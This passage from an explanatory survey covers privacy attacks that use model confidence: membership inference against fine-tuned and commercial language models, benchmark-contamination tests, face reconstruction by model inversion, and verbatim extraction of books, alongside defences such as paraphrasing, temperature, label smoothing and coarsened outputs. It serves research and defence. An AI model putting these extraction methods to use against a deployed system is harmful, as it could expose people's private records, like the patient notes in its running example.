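| Average loss | 31.5% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Ratio to public model | 38.8% | 28.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Low-confidence tokens | 42.5% | 38.4% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Windows | 42.0% | 37.7% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| EZ-MIA | 46.9% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

The low-confidence attack was slightly better than the window attack on the clinical notes and worse on the synthetic ones. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that it often performs worse than both newer attacks at low false-positive rates, and consider simplicity its main appeal.

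Results differ much more between the two datasets than between the best attacks. Each model trained on 15,000 of the clinical notes and about 79,000 of the synthetic ones, which may partly explain this, but the notes also differ in content. A hospital could not predict its own risk from the results on either dataset.

If half of the candidates are members, an attack that finds 42.5% of members is right about 98% of the time when it flags a candidate as a member. If only 1% of the candidates are members, it is right about 30% of the time. The harm also depends on what the notes contain, as Tonekaboni and colleagues argued in their 2025 study of a model for medical codes.

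Developers can weaken these attacks by changing what the model learns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In its most restrictive setting, it reduced the window attack's AUROC on the Khan Academy lessons from 83.7% to 57.8%, but the model predicted the lessons somewhat less well.

A method called SOFT goes further by selecting the 30% of training texts on which the model has the lowest loss and paraphrasing half of each one. This lowered the AUROC to 49.4% without measurably worsening the model's predictions. The protection is surprisingly complete given that 70% of the texts kept their exact wording, and the result needs confirmation on other datasets. Paraphrasing protects the wording of a note more than its content. Duan and colleagues found that attacks confidently classify a lightly edited member as a non-member,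 so an attacker who tests Anna's original note could fail even if the model had learned about her hives from a paraphrase.

### What a higher temperature does

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that changes only the model's confidence. They applied temperatures above 1 to the model fine-tuned on the Khan Academy lessons.

| Temperature | AUROC, ratio of average losses | AUROC, windows | Members found at 1% false positives, windows |
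|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.3% | 83.7% | 14.6% |
| 1.1 | 69.0% | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| 1.2 | 67.4% | 82.1% | 14.0% |
| 1.5 | 62.4% | 76.3% | 8.9% |

Temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 reduced the window attack's AUROC by less than 2% of its value. At a temperature of 1.5, the AUROC fell by 8.8% and the share of members found fell by 39%, but the model's writing became repetitive, incoherent and off-topic.

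For classifiers, an attacker who receives the full list of probabilities can undo the temperature exactly. The attacker in this test receives only the probability of each token in the text, which is not enough to undo it, but the attack still worked. Chen and colleagues explain that the temperature changes the losses of the fine-tuned model and the reference model in the same way, so the model with the lower loss usually stays the same. The temperature weakened the ratio of average losses more, because that ratio depends on the size of the differences.

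A service could avoid damaging the writing by generating text at the normal temperature and flattening only the probabilities it reports. But if those probabilities were accurate to begin with, the reported ones would be too low for the most likely tokens, and users would lose the accurate confidence estimates the service was meant to provide.

The test shows what happens when a language model becomes less confident, but not what happens when it becomes better calibrated, because Chen and colleagues did not report calibration error at any temperature. A temperature of 1.2 might have corrected overconfidence or created underconfidence. The studies by Duan, Hayes, Shi, Nik Khah, Jawad and their colleagues compare attacks, models and datasets, but none varies calibration and measures the leak. Together, these studies leave the dispute over how calibration affects the leak unsettled for language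 models.

The experiment outlined earlier for classifiers, with the window attack added, would also be practical for fine-tuned language models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their main model on a dataset in only one to two hours on three graphics processors. The tiny gap in average confidence on the Khan Academy lessons suggests that calibration error alone would poorly predict the attack's success.

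## Stated confidence and "I don't know" as signals of training data

A chat user who can't see token probabilities can still ask a language model to state its confidence. If asked how Anna reacted to her second infusion, the clinic's fine-tuned model might answer "hives" and add that it is 90% sure, or it might answer "I don't know". An attacker who can see token probabilities can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and look up the probability of "yes".

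The stated percentage and the probability of "yes" can disagree. A model might write "90%" and still give "yes" a probability of only 60%.

### PaCoST and the probability of "yes"

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, built a test on the probability of "yes". They wanted to detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions of a benchmark and therefore scores higher on it than it should. The test has three steps:

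1. A language model rephrases every question in the benchmark. The meaning and the correct answer stay the same.
2. The model under test answers both versions. It then sees each question together with the answer it gave, and must reply "yes" or "no" to whether that answer is correct. The probability of "yes" is its confidence, written c for the original question and c′ for the rephrased one.
3. A paired t-test checks whether c exceeds c′ by more than chance would explain.

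For n questions, let d̄ be the average of c − c′ and s its standard deviation. The test calculates

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

and converts t into a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this large if the original wording gave the model no extra confidence. If the p-value is below 0.05, Zhang and colleagues call the benchmark contaminated.

The rephrased question serves the same purpose as a reference model in other attacks. A question should be about equally difficult in either wording, so subtracting c′ removes most of the effect of difficulty.

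To try the test on known cases, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark published after both models, so neither could have seen them earlier. Another 400 WMDP questions stayed out of the training data. The p-values were:

| Questions | Number tested | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned | Llama 2, original | Mistral, original |
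|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| In the fine-tuning data | 500 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| In the fine-tuning data | 100 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Not in it | 400 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Not in it | 200 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Not in it | 100 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Every result is on the correct side of 0.05. The original models' results matter most because they show that rephrasing these questions did not by itself produce a significant difference. The p-values are unstable, though. Across five random seeds, the fine-tuned Llama 2's p-value ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.01.

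The effect was also small, judging by the p-values. With 1,000 questions, a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a t of about 5.3, so Llama 2's average gain in confidence was about a sixth of the standard deviation of the differences. For Mistral it was about a ninth. If the differences on unseen questions follow a bell curve with the same spread and an average of zero, an attacker who used the difference for a single question would have an AUROC of about 55% against Llama 2 and 53% against Mistral. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the effect detectable, but an attacker with only one note about Anna can't do that. Zhang and colleagues describe PaCoST as unsuitable for single records.

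They chose the probability of "yes" partly because the probability of the answer itself was uninformative. The fine-tuned Llama 2 gave its chosen option a probability close to 100% whether the option was right or wrong. A fixed threshold on the probability of the correct answer flagged 86% of the training questions and 40% of the others. They explain that this only separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, as the gap attack does.

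The result fits both sides of the dispute over calibration. Because the model was overconfident, nobody could pick out the training questions just from how sure it was of its chosen option. But someone with the answer key could still see that the model was right about twice as often on those questions.

### How PaCoST fared in later use

Zhang and colleagues then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, 24 had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. They call these cases suspected contamination because they had no record of what the models had trained on. For the same reason, the results cannot show how often the test is wrong outside the laboratory.

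Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, ran PaCoST on a case where they did know the answer. They continued the training of Pythia-410m, a small open model, on text that included several datasets it had not seen before. They then applied PaCoST to the model from before and after this extra training:

| Dataset | p-value before training on it | p-value after training on it |
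|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.045 |
| Hacker News | 0.683 | 0.999 |
| ArXiv | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| Common Crawl | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Reddit | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

PaCoST flagged PubMed, Common Crawl and Reddit in both models and the other two datasets in neither, so its results did not show whether a model had trained on any of them. For PubMed, the evidence of training was far stronger in the model that had never seen the dataset. Shetty and colleagues attribute these failures to the rephrasing, because a language model's paraphrase differs in style from the original and the test may detect that difference.

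The comparison put PaCoST at a disadvantage. The test was designed for questions with answers, and Shetty and colleagues adapted it to ordinary prose by asking the model whether a passage was "correct". That question doesn't suit a Reddit post, and Pythia-410m was not trained to follow instructions. But the paraphrase problem could also affect question benchmarks, and the clean results on WMDP rule it out only for that benchmark and those two models.

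Their own method instead tries to show that a model did not train on a dataset. It ranks the documents by the probability the model assigns to their least predictable tokens. Two models that were not trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly, but training a model on them changes its ranking. On PubMed, a model's rank correlation with a larger Pythia model fell from 0.84 to 0.33 after extra training on the documents.

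To decide how low a correlation has to be, Shetty and colleagues build a third model by training a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also making it imitate the model under test. If the model under test agrees more closely with the original reference model than with this copy, they conclude that it was not trained on the dataset.

The method correctly cleared four Pythia models of training on eight datasets and never wrongly cleared the further-trained model. With a reference model of 160 million parameters instead of 1 billion, however, it wrongly cleared the further-trained model on three of the four datasets tested. The method also needs token probabilities, so a chat user could not run it.

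A high p-value from PaCoST means that the test found too little evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark, but it doesn't rule out training. The benchmark may have been small, or the model may have been equally confident on the original and rephrased questions.

### Would a stated percentage work as well?

Zhang and colleagues considered asking the model for a percentage but rejected the idea because models often use only a few different values. This objection is weaker than it seems for a test on a whole dataset. Suppose a model's underlying confidence is 2 points higher on the original questions, and it rounds every number to the nearest 10%. Most pairs of questions will get the same percentage, but about one pair in five will fall on different sides of a rounding boundary and differ by 10 points, so the average difference is still 2 points.

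Rounding adds little noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, rounding raises it to about 15.5, and the attacker needs about 7% more questions for the same certainty. This calculation assumes that the underlying confidence varies widely from question to question. If the model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, very few pairs will differ and the signal may disappear.

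More seriously, training on a record may not change the stated percentage at all. The model computes the probability of "yes" directly, but the percentage it writes may mostly reflect how people write about certainty, or what the developer rewarded during training. A model could recall Anna's note perfectly and still write "90%", the same figure it writes for a stranger.

Better calibration would make the percentage more useful to an attacker. If the fine-tuned Llama 2's stated confidence were calibrated on both groups of questions, it would differ between them by 46 points, as the model's accuracy does. That gap would be easy to see even in rounded numbers. As with classifiers, this would mainly help attackers who do not know the right answers.

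The claim that stated percentages reveal membership is still a prediction, untested in the work discussed here. Zhang and colleagues rejected stated percentages without testing them as a membership signal, and Shetty and colleagues kept to the probability of "yes" when they adapted PaCoST. The attacks described below, which use only a model's text, do not elicit percentages either.

A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could fine-tune a model on half of a set of records, then ask the same questions about both halves and request a confidence percentage with each answer. They would need to word the request in several ways, since a single wording might produce "95%" every time. They would also need to check whether the percentages identify the records the model was trained on better than whether the answers are correct does.

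An attacker without token probabilities could also estimate the probability of "yes" by asking the same yes-or-no question many times. If the true probability is 92%, the share of "yes" replies in 100 tries will usually be within about 5 points of it. This works only if the service samples replies randomly at the normal temperature. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this workaround and say PaCoST cannot be used on models that hide their probabilities.

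### What "I don't know" gives away

The argument that overconfidence hides training data also applies to refusals. If a model confidently answers questions about every patient, the fact that it answers one about Anna doesn't reveal whether her notes were in its training data. But if it answers for Anna and replies "I don't know" for patients whose notes it wasn't trained on, each answer points to a training record. If a model refused exactly where its training data had gaps, anyone could find out what it had learned by asking enough questions.

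One problem with this argument is that a model's knowledge of a fact does not show which document it learned the fact from. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions about documents it trained on, and an attacker wants to know whether it trained on a particular one. If the model could answer only 3% of such questions without the document, an answer is 30 times as likely when the document was in the training data. If 1% of candidate documents were in the training data, an answer raises the probability for this document from 1% to 23%. But if the fact also appears elsewhere and the model could answer 60% of the time without the document, an answer raises the probability only to 1.5%.

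Anna's note may well be the only source for her reaction to an infusion. In that case, a correct answer suggests that the note was in the training data, but it also reveals to anyone who asks that she had hives, which is probably the greater harm. A refusal to answer about a stranger reveals much less, since it shows only that the stranger's note was probably not in the training data. The clinic could hide this difference by having the model guess about strangers, but the model would then invent medical histories.

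Refusals also depend on the prompt. A developer can make a model refuse more often by changing its instructions, without retraining it. A model fine-tuned on English notes may answer a question in English but not the same question in German, so an attacker who asked only in German would wrongly conclude that the record was missing from the training data. A model may also refuse a question about a named patient's health because of a safety rule.

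An attacker can avoid some of these problems by asking multiple-choice questions. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four about each record, such as which hospital treated a patient. They classified the record as a member of the training data if the target model answered at least two correctly. The attack needs only the model's chosen options. Its AUROC averaged 87.3% over six models and four datasets. On a set of invented patient records it was 81.5%, and the researchers attribute the lower score partly to the models' safety policies.

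The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Chen, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the models on half of each dataset, using records published after the models' original training data ended. They trained three of the four open models for 100 passes over the records and the fourth for 200, whereas fine-tuning typically takes only a few. Most of the records were short sentences built from a template, and the questions asked for the facts that filled the blanks. The results show that a model can reveal heavily memorised facts through its choices, but they provide little evidence about a document that a model saw once in pretraining.

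The threshold of two correct answers is also too low for an accusation. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random will get at least two of the four questions right 26% of the time. If 1% of candidates were members and the attack found all of them, only about 4% of its accusations would be right. Requiring four correct answers would cut the false alarm rate for random guesses to 0.4%, but the attack would then miss any member for which the model got even one question wrong.

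Even with forced choices, the wording of the questions affected the results. On film and television records, simple questions gave an AUROC of 82% against a Llama 2 model, while more elaborate questions about the same facts gave 72%. Adding an instruction not to mention or allude to specific examples lowered the average AUROC across all models and datasets from 87.3% to 75.3%. The training data was the same in each case, so an attacker cannot treat a wrong answer as proof that a record was absent. The experiment did not count refusals, so it does not show how much "I don't know" would add.

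### Recovering probabilities from sampled text

Other attacks check how closely a model's output follows a record's wording, rather than testing the model's knowledge of the record. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) had a model continue the opening of a text many times and measured how much of the real continuation appeared in the attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5, this gave an AUROC of 64% on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. An older attack, which asks the model to pick the original from a list that includes paraphrases, reached 55%. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to attack.

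Once a long continuation differs from the original text, every later word follows from that difference and reveals little about the original. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, therefore sample one word at a time. Their attack, SimMIA, gives the model the true beginning of the text, samples several candidates for the next word, then adds the true word and repeats.

In the clinic example, the fine-tuned model gave "hives" a probability of 5% after "Anna developed". In 100 samples, the word would appear about five times, enough for a usable estimate. With only 10 samples, there is a 60% chance that it would never appear, and the attacker would then estimate its probability as zero. SimMIA reduces this problem by giving partial credit for words with a similar meaning, such as "rash".

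Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turn such samples into an estimate of the text's average log-probability. Their attack, WPMIA, makes this estimate three times: for the text alone (L₀), after several texts known to be non-members (Lₙ), and after several known members (Lₘ). The membership score is

score = (Lₙ − Lₘ) / L₀

If the three values are −2.0, −2.4 and −1.8, the score is 0.3. If the added texts make no difference, the score is zero. Niu and colleagues expect members to score higher because putting non-members in front of a text tends to lower the model's predictions more if the model was trained on that text.

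Both teams tested three commercial models from 2025 on WikiMIA-25, a newer version of the benchmark. Niu and colleagues also reran SimMIA:

| Model | AUROC, SimMIA as first reported | AUROC, SimMIA rerun | AUROC, WPMIA | Members found by WPMIA at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7% | 60.5% | 66.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 74.1% | 78.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 75.7% | 83.3% | 91.0% | 67.3% |

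WPMIA found 42% of members on average. The two results for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by 26 points, although both teams took 10 samples per word. Some variation is normal with only 120 members and 120 non-members in the test, but a gap this large suggests that the attack depends on details of the setup that neither team has identified.

A larger problem is that the members in WikiMIA-25 date from 2015 and 2016, while the non-members date from 2025, so an attack may again succeed by detecting a text's date. The added texts may make this worse, because seven articles from 2025 could make another from 2025 easier to predict, whether or not the model had trained on any of them.

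Results on the original WikiMIA, which also separates members from non-members by date, are consistent with this concern. Against an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, WPMIA's AUROC was between 55% and 62% without the added texts and about 85% with them. When Niu and colleagues instead added correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub rather than Wikipedia, AUROC fell to 57% on the shortest texts. The added texts evidently must resemble the texts under test, so the attack may partly measure which group a text resembles more. Running the attack on a model trained on neither group would settle this, because any remaining success could not come from membership.

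MIMIR, a benchmark drawn from the Pile, does not separate members from non-members by date. On MIMIR, WPMIA averaged between 71% and 73% for four open models, while average loss, which requires token probabilities, scored between 72% and 74%. This test used a version of MIMIR that keeps only non-members that share few seven-word sequences with the training data, which makes every attack look stronger. Both attacks had this advantage, so they can still be compared, and hiding the token probabilities lowered the attacker's score by only about one point.

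Having only text weakened the attack more on a commercial model. Yi and Li tested GPT-4.1-mini, whose interface can return token probabilities. SimMIA's AUROC was 85.3% with text alone and 93.7% when it also had the probabilities and how the text was split into tokens. Both figures come from WikiMIA-25, so they may be inflated by date differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't.

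Sampling also takes many queries. Testing fewer than 240 texts of about 32 words with WPMIA took about 240,000 requests to each commercial model, with 10 samples per word under each of three conditions. The requests to GPT-5-Chat cost $267, a little over a dollar per text. At that price, an attacker could easily afford to test one note about Anna, but screening a hospital's whole archive would be expensive.

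## From confidence to the training data itself

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have a record. In model inversion, an attacker who has no record of Anna instead tries many inputs and keeps whatever makes the model more confident.

### Searching for a face

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tried model inversion on face recognition. They trained models to name the person in a photograph, using 400 black-and-white pictures of 40 people. The attacker has the model and a name. Starting from a blank image, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's confidence in that name, then adjusts every pixel slightly to raise it. The attacker repeats these steps until the confidence stops improving.

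Online workers then saw each reconstructed face beside five photographs and had to pick the same person or say that the person was absent. For faces reconstructed from the simplest model, which has no hidden layers, they were right 75% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. When the person was among the photographs, they picked the right one up to 87% of the time. Faces reconstructed from two deeper networks were blurrier, and workers were right less often.

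The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes a higher figure, 95%, in its guidance on AI security. That figure applies only to the simplest model and to "skilled" workers, whom Fredrikson and colleagues defined as those who got at least 75% of their answers right. Selecting workers by their scores raises the average.

The photographs in this test were not in the training data, so a correct match shows that the reconstruction looks like the person, not that it copies a training photograph. The simplest model's arithmetic suggests why it usually won't be a copy. The model has a weight for each combination of pixel and name. Training adjusts a name's weights by adding that person's photographs and subtracting other people's, in proportion to the model's errors. Raising confidence in the name therefore produces a blend of the person's seven training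 photographs, with features common to other people removed.

That blend is private because each class represents one person. In the hospital's immunotherapy model, a class contains many patients, so the same search would produce the blood values of a typical responder, which would reveal little about Anna.

Confidence can also reveal a fact about a specific person. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked two decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys with questions about infidelity and pornography. The attacker knows a respondent's other answers, tries each possible answer to the sensitive question, and keeps the one that best fits the tree and the number of training records on each branch. The attack produced no false positives for respondents in the training data but was much less precise for other people, so it was exploiting more than general patterns.

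### What label smoothing does to the search

Searching pixel by pixel works poorly on deep networks because it tends to find images that get high confidence but look nothing like the person. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) introduced an attack that searches only images produced by a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels.

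Struppek and colleagues used attacks of this kind to compare positive, zero and negative label smoothing. With a smoothing factor α and C classes, the training target for the right class is

1 − α + α/C

and every other class gets α/C. For 530 people, α = 0.1 gives the right person a target of about 90%, and α = −0.05 gives a target of about 105%. No probability can reach 105%, so training with negative smoothing keeps pushing the network towards certainty even when its confidence is already close to 100%.

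They trained three network architectures on FaceScrub, with 530 people, and on CelebA, with 1,000. Their main attack, Plug & Play, selects promising generated faces, adjusts them, and keeps those on which the network stays confident after cropping and flipping. They measured success in three ways: how often a separate network recognised the person, how far the reconstructions were from the nearest training photograph in a face-comparison network, and how well a new classifier trained only on reconstructions recognised the real training photographs. The results for ResNet-152 were:

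| Dataset and smoothing | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Faces recognised | Distance to training photographs | Accuracy of new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, positive | 97.4% | 19.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 | 71.0% |
| FaceScrub, none | 94.9% | 6.2% | 94.3% | 0.71 | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub, negative | 91.5% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 1.23 | 16.5% |
| CelebA, positive | 95.1% | 45.5% | 92.9% | 0.61 | 66.1% |
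| CelebA, none | 87.1% | 9.0% | 81.8% | 0.74 | 59.8% |
| CelebA, negative | 83.6% | 21.8% | 26.4% | 1.04 | 7.1% |

The calibration error here squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in the usual ECE.

Negative smoothing more than doubled ResNet-152's calibration error on both datasets and lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points. The lower accuracy does not explain why it protected against the attack. When Struppek and colleagues stopped training an unsmoothed network at 91.7% accuracy on FaceScrub, the attack still produced recognisable faces 89.7% of the time.

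Positive smoothing also made calibration worse, so these results do not show that better calibration exposes faces. On CelebA, the positively smoothed network was right 95.1% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce a calibration error of at most 22%. Most of the 45.5% error must therefore come from underconfidence. Positive smoothing improved calibration in only one of the six combinations of network and dataset, a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub, where the error fell from 18.7% to 4.5%. There the reconstructions were slightly closer to the training photographs, but the separate network recognised slightly fewer of the reconstructions.

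A two-dimensional example explains the effect better than calibration error does. Struppek and colleagues started with a point in one class and moved it until the network was 95% confident that it belonged to another. With ordinary labels, the search took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive label smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away, because the network was highly confident only near its training data. With negative label smoothing, the network was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped after 53 steps, far from the target class.

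They also ran six attacks on lower-resolution CelebA images, one of them in two versions. The table shows how often each produced a recognisable face:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | No smoothing | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Whole network | 16.0% | 25.4% | 5.9% |
| KED | Whole network | 43.6% | 68.9% | 24.1% |
| LOMMA with GMI | Whole network | 53.6% | 51.0% | 39.2% |
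| LOMMA with KED | Whole network | 73.0% | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| PLG-MI | Whole network | 71.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| RLB-MI | Confidence scores | 52.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |
| BREP-MI | Answers only | 49.0% | 56.3% | 48.7% |

Negative smoothing barely affected BREP-MI, which does not use confidence. It did not lower PLG-MI's score either, although that attack produced much poorer-quality images.

### False certainty about strangers

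In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) traced part of the protection to overconfidence about unfamiliar faces. On faces of people outside the training data, the top probability averaged 42% for an ordinary network and 90% with negative smoothing. A search for Anna's face usually starts from a stranger's. If the network is already almost certain that the stranger is Anna, its confidence can hardly rise, so it no longer guides the search towards her.

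They tested this by changing only the temperature, which left the networks' answers the same. Raising it from 4 to 35 on a defended network lowered average confidence on unseen examples from 90% to 37% and raised the attack's success from 29% to 84%. Lowering the temperature of an undefended network raised confidence on unseen examples from 38% to 94% and cut the attack's success from 90% to 56%.

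This is direct evidence that overconfidence can hide training data from an attack guided by confidence. But overconfidence doesn't remove the data. An attacker who has the whole network can cancel the temperature, which would leave the network as exposed as it was without the defense.

The false certainty is also harmful in itself. Suppose a face-recognition system sets its threshold to accept 95% of enrolled people. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network would also accept 19% of strangers, and the network with negative smoothing would accept 98%.

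In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed how the Plug & Play search measures progress and let it take larger steps. Against negative smoothing on FaceScrub, the attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Struppek and colleagues had tried similar changes one at a time and reached at most 23.6%. Against an undefended network, the adapted attack raised the success rate from 82.3% to 96.9%. Negative smoothing therefore still helped, but its apparent benefit shrank from 72 percentage points to 28.

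Zhang and colleagues propose Mixup as an alternative, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. On FaceScrub, it cut an attack's success rate from 85.9% to 10.9% and also lowered the network's confidence on strangers' faces, which suggests that a network can resist inversion without being overconfident. However, on CelebA, Smith and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded 66.8% of the time against a Mixup network, almost as often as against an undefended one (69.5%). The 10.9% may therefore also reflect a poorly adapted attack.

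The measured recognition rate also depends on which network judges the reconstructed faces. For one target network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, the usual judge recognised 43% of the reconstructions. A judge trained in the same way as the target recognised 90% of the same images.

### The probability of a whole passage

A language model can reproduce its training data simply by writing it out. Researchers call this extraction, and token probabilities give the chance that it happens. The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on:

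P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the sentence "Anna developed hives after her second infusion", the clinic's fine-tuned model gave the six words after "Anna" probabilities of 20%, 5%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 25%. Their product is 0.0045%, so after "Anna" the model would write the rest about once in 22,000 tries. The public model would write it about once in 460,000 tries. If the clinic's model had memorised the note and gave each word 97%, it would write the rest 83% of the time.

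Long passages need much higher probabilities per token. Fifty tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of about 0.5%. At 50% each, the combined probability is less than one in a quadrillion.

This is why a model can reveal that a text was in its training data without reproducing the text. In Chen and colleagues' model of Khan Academy lessons, the typical token probability was 28.7%. At that rate, the model would have about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of writing a particular 50-token passage, yet their window attack worked well on it.

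### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this product to measure how much text 14 models had memorised from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly when sampling each token from the 40 most likely. They repeated this every 10 characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

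Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one passage above a chosen threshold:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
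| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both titles. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised an average of only about 0.6% across random passages from the collection, but it had memorised a few famous books almost completely.

A longer prompt can reveal more of a text. For Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Low coverage with short prompts is therefore weak evidence that a text is safe from extraction.

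To test whether high probabilities just mean that published prose is predictable, Cooper and colleagues ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached a probability of a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Longer prompts did not change this. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book from Books3. Phi 4 could reproduce only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

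### Steering a search and sorting the results

In face reconstruction, the model's confidence guides which change to make next. Token probabilities can guide the search for text in the same way. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable continuations at each step. Whenever the model stopped generating, they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

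An attacker can also use a model's confidence to sort text the model has already written. If the clinic's model produces a hundred plausible notes about Anna, the attacker cannot tell from the wording which one is real. They can rank the notes with a reference-based membership attack, using the public model as the reference, but may again mistake common medical phrases for memorised ones.

Overconfidence can interfere with both uses. It can stop a search for a face too early, as negative smoothing did. Memorised notes also become harder to tell from invented ones if the model gives the invented notes very high probabilities.

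A well-calibrated model can still reveal text it has memorised. If it assigns 99% probability to each next token of a memorised book and is right 99% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated on that text. Raising the temperature would make exact copies rarer in randomly sampled text, but it would not erase them from the model. Suppose that at each of 50 steps the right token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has 10%. A temperature of 2 lowers the right token's probability to 75% and the chance of an exact copy from 0.5% to about one in 1.8 million. But the right token remains the most likely at every step, so anyone who always picks the most likely token gets the whole passage.

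### Completing text that was not in the training data

A model can also complete a passage that never appeared verbatim in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

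The researchers searched the original training data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They then applied a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence. New models trained on the filtered data still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

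Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce this effect deliberately. They fine-tuned models on many copies of a recent text, each with different tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word, although about half the tokens in each copy were wrong.

A confident, exact completion of a long and unusual passage is therefore strong evidence that the passage's content reached the model, but not that a particular document was in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B may have learned some of *Harry Potter* from quotations on websites as well as from Books3. For the same reason, deleting a document from the training data and retraining may not remove its content from the model. If Anna's discharge letter repeats most of her infusion note, the clinic's model might still be able to write the note after being retrained without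 it.

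## Withholding or coarsening the confidence score

One defence against attackers who exploit a model's confidence is to release less of it. A hospital could round a 97% confidence score to the nearest 10%, or return probabilities for only the few most likely diagnoses. It could also return the answer with no probability, add noise to the scores, or replace them with a short list of likely answers. These measures leave the trained model and anything it has memorised unchanged, so they help only if an attacker cannot recover the memorised information from the remaining output.

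### Rounding, fewer classes and bare labels

Shokri and colleagues tested several of these measures against their shadow-model attack. They trained one small network on shopping records and another on the Texas hospital records, each with 100 classes, and varied the output the attacker received. For comparison, they tried L2 regularization, which changes the training but not the output format. An attacker who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

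| Measure | Model accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, shopping | Model accuracy, hospital | Attack accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top three classes only | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Top class with its probability | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Top class without a probability | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
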